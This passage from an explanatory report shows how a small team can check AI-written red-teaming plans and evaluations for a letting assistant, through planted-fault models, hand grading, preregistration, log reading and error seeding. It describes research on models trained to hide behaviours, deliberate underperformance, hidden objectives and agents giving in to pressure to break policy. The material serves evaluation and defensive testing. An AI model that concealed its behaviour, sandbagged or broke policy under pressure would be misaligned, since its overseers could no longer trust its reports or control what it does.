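The five could also ask another AI system to review the advice of the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same errors. If each misses a share *m* of errors, and their misses have a correlation *ρ* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), then:

share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Suppose two systems each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss only 9% of errors. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, both miss about 22% (0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21), so the second system catches only 28% of the errors the first missed, instead of 70%.

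Reviewers also flag good advice by mistake. The next table uses the same 40 pieces of advice, 4 wrong and 36 right, and assumes that each reviewer flags 10% of the right ones. The team rechecks anything that either reviewer flags.

| Reviewers (invented figures) | Wrong advice flagged, of 4 | Right advice flagged, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Two, independent | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| Two, correlation of 0.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

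The second correlated reviewer adds about 0.3 caught errors and 1.3 false alarms. The five team members then have to decide which flags to believe, and they have no better basis for judging a review than for judging the original advice.

Approval from both reviewers is what Goldman calls agreement among experts, and he showed when it counts as evidence. Suppose that expert X believes a claim and expert Y agrees. Y's agreement adds something only if Y is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false:

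P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is false)

If the two probabilities are equal, Y adds nothing, however reliable Y may be. An extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone, even though each is right as often as the guru. Y doesn't have to work in complete isolation, however. Y provides real support if Y hears X's reasons, looks for objections that X never considered and finds that they fail.

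With the figures above, one approval reduces the chance that a piece of advice is wrong from 10% to 3.6%, and a second, independent approval reduces it to 1.2%. If the misses and the false alarms each have a correlation of 0.6, the second approval reduces it only to 2.7%. A team that treats the two approvals as independent will then estimate the remaining risk at less than half its true value.

The correlation of 0.6 is invented, and the true figure for advice on alignment practice is unknown. Bowkis and colleagues point to overlap in training data, which is a reason to doubt that a second company's product is an independent reviewer. A reviewer can also lose its independence by reading the first system's work, as happened with the persuasive write-ups that Greenblatt described.

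Liu and Gao's main experiment shows how selective this dependence can be. They had language models look for vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions, and gave them notes from a program that analyses code without running it. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances, which claimed the code contained a safety check that it lacked, or false alarms, which claimed a check was missing when it was there. The study covered 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions and 11 configurations of models from four companies.

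False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often than false assurances. When told that a check was missing, a model often looked for it and found it, but it tended not to look when told the check was there. True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points, a difference that could be chance.

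The same weakness appeared in models from several companies, so switching suppliers wouldn't necessarily remove it. Telling the models to be careful didn't work reliably either. The most promising instruction, to treat assurances as claims that needed verifying, raised accuracy by 18 points at first but not on new functions. It worked better to have a model check each note against the code in a separate request and then show it which ones had failed. With this procedure, one model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points, with no loss when the notes were true. For another model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

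That procedure raised the detection of errors without making the model reject true notes, which is more than most of the aids tested on people achieved. However, each claim could be checked against the code, and the letting team will often have nothing like that to check against. Some claims in a red-teaming plan are just as easy to check. If the plan says that it covers realistic tenant conversations, the team can give the reviewer the 200 messages without the plan's claim and ask how many of them continue an earlier exchange. The answer would be none, and the five could confirm it themselves. They couldn't check a claim that the plan covers every serious kind of attack in this way, because there is nothing comparable to count.

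## What can a team test for itself, and when does it need an expert?

The letting-software team can settle some doubts about a red-teaming plan by experiment instead of by reading it. If the AI system claims that a test will reveal a certain fault, the team can put that fault into a copy of their assistant and see whether the test finds it. The result makes up for some of the judgement they lack, but someone still has to choose the fault, which is much harder without experience.

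### A model with a known fault

In a known-answer test, a team runs a method on a case where it already knows the correct result, to see whether the method finds it. To check an evaluation this way, the team needs one model that has the fault the evaluation is meant to detect and one that doesn't.

The cheapest way to make a faulty model is a hidden instruction. The engineers could tell a copy of the assistant to give out any address, from a list of invented ones, after eight friendly messages. They would then proceed as follows:

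1. Write down the fault and the result that would count as finding it.
2. Talk to the faulty copy until it gives out an address, to confirm that the fault is there.
3. Run the AI system's 200 attack messages on the faulty copy and on the ordinary assistant.
4. Compare the two results.

Each of the 200 messages is sent in its own fresh chat, so the faulty copy passes. The five now have proof that the plan misses a serious fault, and they didn't need red-teaming experience to understand it.

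Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, checked their own evaluation tool in this way. Bloom writes conversations designed to bring out a behaviour that the user describes, runs them on a model and scores the replies. The researchers used hidden instructions to give Claude models ten different quirks, then ran 50 conversations with each instructed model and 50 with the same model uninstructed. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the quirks. The tenth was self-promotion, and the researchers found from the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. A novice who saw only the two similar scores could easily have discarded an evaluation that was working.

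The same experiments show that a poor choice of settings can make a good tool ineffective. One quirk was growing more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. With most models playing the user, the model instructed to show this quirk scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary one on Bloom's ten-point scale, but with GPT-5 the difference was about 1 point. A team that chose GPT-5 would have had an evaluation that barely detected the quirk, and would have discovered this only by testing the evaluation on a model known to have it.

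A team can also use ready-made faulty models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and extra training not to admit it. They also released versions of a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B. One of the behaviours is deferring to users who are wrong, which matters to a company whose assistant might agree with a tenant that no rent is due in December. The company's team could test its evaluation for that fault by running it on an AuditBench model that has the fault and on ordinary Llama. However, ordinary Llama may also show the fault to some degree, because the researchers did not remove its existing quirks.

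An evaluation that finds a planted fault may still miss a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a fault trained in deliberately may leave clearer traces than one that emerges by itself. Detection also depended heavily on the training method. Across its tools, an AI investigator found the hidden behaviour in an average of 51.3% of runs on the group of models that was easiest to examine and 22.2% on the hardest. The team should therefore try blatant versions of a fault and also weak ones, such as a copy that gives out an address only when the user claims to be a relative.

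### Checking the grader by hand

If a language model grades the replies, the team can also grade a representative sample and compare the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this comparison. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

Two members of the team should label the same replies separately, without seeing the grader's verdicts. If their labels often differ, they need a clearer definition of failure before they can conclude that the grader is wrong.

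A random sample will usually contain too few failures to show whether the grader catches them. If the assistant fails 2% of the time, 40 random replies have about a 45% chance of containing no failures (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). The team can add failures from the faulty copy, although these may be easier to recognise than natural ones. Even then, 40 replies are enough to reveal a bad grader but far too few to adjust a low estimated failure rate for the grader's false alarms.

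Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 conversations and compared their scores with those of 11 language models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it put the conversations in exactly the same order as the humans. That is a good result, but a grader that scored every conversation two points too high would have a perfect rank correlation and could still raise many false alarms. The researchers therefore also checked agreement on low, medium and high scores, and found it was best at the two extremes. They had refined the grader's instructions by studying Claude models' mistakes, so a team that uses different instructions or another model can't assume its grader is as good.

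The check fails when the labellers and the grader share a misunderstanding. For example, the assistant might reply, "I can't share her address, but she lives above the bakery on Mill Lane." If the labellers and the grader all count this as a refusal, they will agree even though the reply reveals where she lives.

### Setting the pass mark first

The five had a pass mark before they sent their first 100 attack messages, but they still learned little from the perfect score. Setting a pass mark in advance doesn't make a weak test better, but it does stop people from changing the mark after they have seen the score, which is tempting when a launch date is close.

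The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports of the results before work on the model begins. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which combines recommendations from the literature on AI evaluation, also includes preregistration. The letting team could write its report in advance and leave the result blank: "X of 300 attacks succeeded. We launch only if X is 0." It should also decide in advance how to score ambiguous replies and crashed runs. METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much such a rule can matter.

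The plan must also cover what happens after a failed test. If the assistant's true failure rate is 1%, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent attacks without a failure (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Suppose the team responds to each failed test with a small change that has no effect, then tests again with 300 new messages. The chance that the assistant passes at least one test rises to about 14% within three tests and about 39% within ten. If the report mentions only the last test, readers can't see that repeated testing raised the chance of a pass. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a scoring scheme for research papers, asks researchers to report failures alongside successes for this kind of reason.

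Rerunning the old list after each change would be even worse. The international guide calls a similar error, adjusting an evaluation on the same data used for the final result, one of the most common and consequential. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the items for the final test, or 100 to 150 messages from a list of 500. This may be too few, so the letting team should first decide how low a failure rate it needs to show, then write enough messages to test for that rate.

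### Reading the logs

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines τ-Bench Airline, a test that resembles the letting team's product. In the test, an AI agent deals with a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and has to follow the airline's policy. The researchers searched the logs of 13 models for tasks that nearly all of them failed, asked language models whether the grading was right, and then checked each one by hand.

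They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an official answer that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average estimated chance that a model would succeed at a task five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so half of the test measured little besides its own errors. Because the search started from failures, it was less likely to find errors that make a task too easy.

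In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, even though their overall scores were similar. Both models are old now, but a company choosing between two current ones for its tenants would want to know how likely each is to give in.

The letting team should keep every message, the full reply, the grader's verdict and reasons, the model version and the settings. It can then read every failure and a random sample of the passes. If 5% of the runs went wrong, a random sample of 60 logs has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those runs (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes doing this kind of quality control before interpreting results. That order is sensible because people read logs less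 critically once they like the score.

A faulty run in the sample helps only if the reader recognises the fault. The five would probably notice empty replies, the same attack in ten versions, or a "Test Tenant" in every conversation, but they might not notice that the attacks stop after the first refusal. The logs also contain only the attacks that somebody ran, so even careful reading can't show the results of any others.

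### A small trial with a way back

The team can also release the assistant to one agency for a month, with staff reading the conversations and a switch that returns tenants to a human. If the assistant handles angry tenants badly because the training data contained no complaints, staff will probably notice within a few weeks. The engineers can then restore the previous version.

A trial is a poor way to look for rare faults. If a fault appears once in 2,000 conversations, a trial of 300 has about a 14% chance of showing it. Tenants at one agency are also unlikely to include someone determined to extract an address.

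Some harms also cannot be undone, so the team would be wise to protect tenants during the trial by giving the assistant no access to real addresses. But the trial would then provide no evidence about whether the assistant keeps addresses private, and the team would have to remember this when somebody proposes restoring access because "the trial went well".

### Planting flaws in a plan

The tests so far all examine the assistant or its evaluation, but a team can also test its reviewers with error seeding, a method from software testing. Someone adds known flaws to a piece of work, other people review it, and the share of planted flaws they find is used to estimate how many real ones they missed.

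Suppose one engineer plants 10 flaws in the red-teaming plan and the other four team members review it. They find 4 of the planted flaws and 6 real ones. If they found 40% of the planted flaws, they may have found 40% of the real ones too:

estimated real flaws = real flaws found / share of planted flaws found = 6 / 0.4 = 15

So about 9 real flaws remain. This estimate is rough even if the method works perfectly, because finding 4 of only 10 planted flaws is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. That range puts the number of real flaws between about 8 and 49.

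The method assumes that planted and real flaws are equally hard to find, which is probably false here. The engineer can plant only flaws that a novice can think of, such as a missing category or a wrong total, and other novices are most likely to find these. If the reviewers find real flaws only half as often as planted ones, there are 30 real flaws and 24 remain. In the worst case, the reviewers can't recognise any of the real flaws, so they find none and the formula gives an estimate of zero.

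No expert has confirmed the 6 "real" flaws, so they are uncertain too. If half are harmless choices that looked odd to the reviewers, the estimate falls from 15 to 7.5.

Error seeding is still useful as a warning. Reviewers who miss six flaws that a colleague thought of in an afternoon shouldn't approve a plan by themselves. A specialist could improve the test a lot by planting realistic flaws, such as a set of attacks that all depend on the same trick. Whoever plants the flaws must keep a list of them and remove them all afterwards.

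Researchers don't appear to have tested whether any of these methods helps novices catch more wrong AI advice on alignment practice. The following table is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | What it can expose | What it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and clean models | An evaluation that misses a chosen fault | Faults that nobody thought of planting |
| Hand-labelled sample | A grader that often disagrees with people | A wrong definition of failure that they share |
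| Pass mark set in advance | A rule that changed after the result | A test that is too easy |
| Logs | Broken runs, repeated attacks, unrealistic details | Attacks that nobody ran |
| Small trial | Faults that appear often in normal use | Rare attacks, bias spread over many conversations |
| Planted flaws | Reviewers who miss even simple flaws | Kinds of flaw that the planter doesn't know |

### Tools and checklists

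Open tools have made some of this work much easier. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents a tool that uses one AI system, the auditor, to hold long conversations with the model under test and another, the judge, to score them. The user writes a short description of each scenario, and the tool simulates the rest. The letting team could use it to run at least the long conversations that its plan left out.

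But the user has to know what to ask for. Anthropic found that models weren't particularly good at inventing high-level audit strategies, and says that Petri works best with specific instructions. Anthropic calls the supplied scenarios and scoring categories "examples rather than recommendations" and advises users to check the judge against conversations they have reviewed themselves. Petri therefore handles the engineering, which two of the five could have done anyway, but the team still has to choose which threat to test for.

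Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether Petri's default scenarios helped an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, identify the hidden behaviours in their 56 models. The investigator could make ten guesses per run. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 30.9% when it also had Petri's reports. With the reports, it identified deference to users more often (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but a hidden concern for animal welfare less often (37 of 64 runs, down from 60).

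This is partly because the investigator relied too much on the reports. After reading them, it asked the model about a third as many questions, and in half of those runs it used its questions to follow up Petri's suggestions. In another case, the reports clearly described a model's growing enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. Nobody has shown that human novices would do the same, but the pattern resembles the automation bias that Lyell and colleagues found in medical students.

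The experiment used the first version of Petri. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Anthropic then built Bloom into the third version and added an option to test a model with the instructions and software it would have in real use. It has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. These changes may have improved the results, but a novice still has to decide which scenarios to write.

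Checklists have a similar gap. The international guide is for organisations that evaluate other people's models, including new ones. The five could follow much of its advice, such as starting with a small run or comparing a model's scores with published ones to check that the hosting company isn't serving a degraded version. But the guide leaves out red teaming, evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and interpretation of results, so it covers neither the team's red-teaming plan nor its reading of evaluation results. It also doesn't specify which steps an organisation with few resources should prioritise.

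*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) provides a checklist that marks each item as low, medium or high effort, which would help a small team plan its time. Its first recommendation is to document known blind spots, but this leaves out the dangerous ones, which the team doesn't know about.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST about its own draft guide, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". No published study seems to have tested whether inexperienced people reach the right conclusions using any of these tools or checklists.

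### Who chooses the test?

The team needs advice on which test to run, and the AI system that wrote the plan is the obvious place to get it. Meridian Labs publishes the documentation for *Petri Bloom* in a format for language models, so that users can ask one for help. Asking a model is convenient, and it is probably fine for installing the software.

Asking the AI system what to test can be circular. Suppose its plan ignores long conversations, and the five ask the same system for ten faults to plant in a copy of the assistant. It suggests ten faults that single messages can trigger. The plan finds all ten, and the team concludes that its detection rate is 100%. The team ran the known-answer test correctly, but both the test and the plan left out faults that appear only in long conversations. Bowkis and colleagues' ten papers with one shared assumption have the same problem.

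A related objection to log analysis is that a language model used to check other models needs checking too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps, so a model can be good at checking logs even if it is unreliable at long tasks. This is a fair answer for reading logs, but it doesn't help a team decide which behaviour to look for.

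Some of the team's checks don't depend on the AI system. Once the engineers have watched the faulty copy give out an address and seen the plan miss it, no further advice from the AI system can change that result. They can also get ideas for faults from the agencies' records and published attack collections. The records will contain real attempts to get other people's details, which no AI system selected, and the collections contain some attempts that the agencies have never seen. But the team can't tell from these sources whether its list of faults is complete. It can either accept the risk that some are missing or ask someone who has seen more assistants fail.

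### Where an expert's hours do the most good

Suppose the five hire a specialist for eight hours, and each of their 40 decisions takes half an hour to review. The specialist can then review 16 of them. If the team chooses those 16 at random, they will include 1.6 of the 4 wrong ones on average, and a specialist who recognises 80% of errors will catch about 1.3. The team doesn't know which decisions are wrong, but it does know which ones it couldn't undo, and catching an error in those matters more. For example, the team can fix a script that selects the wrong letters after the engineers notice the problem, but it can't undo the decision to give the assistant access to real addresses.

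The team should spend some of its hours choosing the threat before it writes or commissions any attacks, since every later result depends on that choice. This may take two kinds of expert, one in red-teaming and one in the letting business. A red-teamer knows how people manipulate chatbots, but may not know that a violent former partner is one of the people most likely to ask a letting agency for an address. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that the makers of red-teaming datasets tend to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the specific users, and they suggest using subject expertise to help define harm. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the organisations that use an AI system know best which risks matter in their work. The support lead and an experienced letting agent could therefore supply much of the knowledge the red-teamer lacks, at little cost.

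The specialist's remaining hours should go to reading the final evaluation. They should see the logs, the messages and the grader's instructions before the AI system's conclusion, so that a persuasive summary doesn't shape what they look for. It is useful to ask "What could go wrong with real tenants that none of these results would show?" because the five are least able to find those gaps themselves.

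This way of dividing the hours is a reasoned suggestion. No experiment has compared it with others.

### Picking the expert

The five can't judge a specialist's reasoning much better than they can judge the AI system's, but they can check some of the specialist's results. If a red-teamer claims to have got an address out of the assistant, the team can ask for the conversation and repeat it, which takes no expertise. If the red-teamer reports finding nothing, the team can't tell whether the assistant is safe or the red-teamer is incompetent.

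The team could therefore give each candidate a short paid trial on the copy with the planted fault, after explaining that the copy has a hidden fault and contains only invented data. A candidate who finds the fault has shown some relevant skill, and one who also finds a fault that the engineers didn't plant has shown more. Failing the trial is weaker evidence about a candidate's skill. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues in which one of four teams didn't find a model's hidden objective. In another experiment, by Taylor and colleagues, people who could only talk to the models couldn't tell which ones were deliberately underperforming. The trial is untested as a way of choosing an expert.

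Small developers will usually have to arrange an outside review themselves. Illinois' SB 315, for example, requires audits only of large developers. The US standards agency has started to test models on data that their developers haven't seen, but the first will be large models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The agency has also drafted a four-stage framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations (ANSI, 2026). This may help the five structure their tests better, but it doesn't supply a reviewer.

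*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* accepts several forms of independent verification for a research claim: another team can repeat the work, outsiders can red-team it and report what they did, or the developers can release their materials in a form designed for others to attack. The last is the cheapest for a small company. The letting team could publish its attack messages, its grader's instructions and the logs from tests with invented tenants, and offer a reward to anyone who gets an invented address out of the assistant. If nobody claims the reward, the team still won't know whether anyone competent tried. It would also have to change the messages for its own later tests, since attackers and future models could learn from the published ones.
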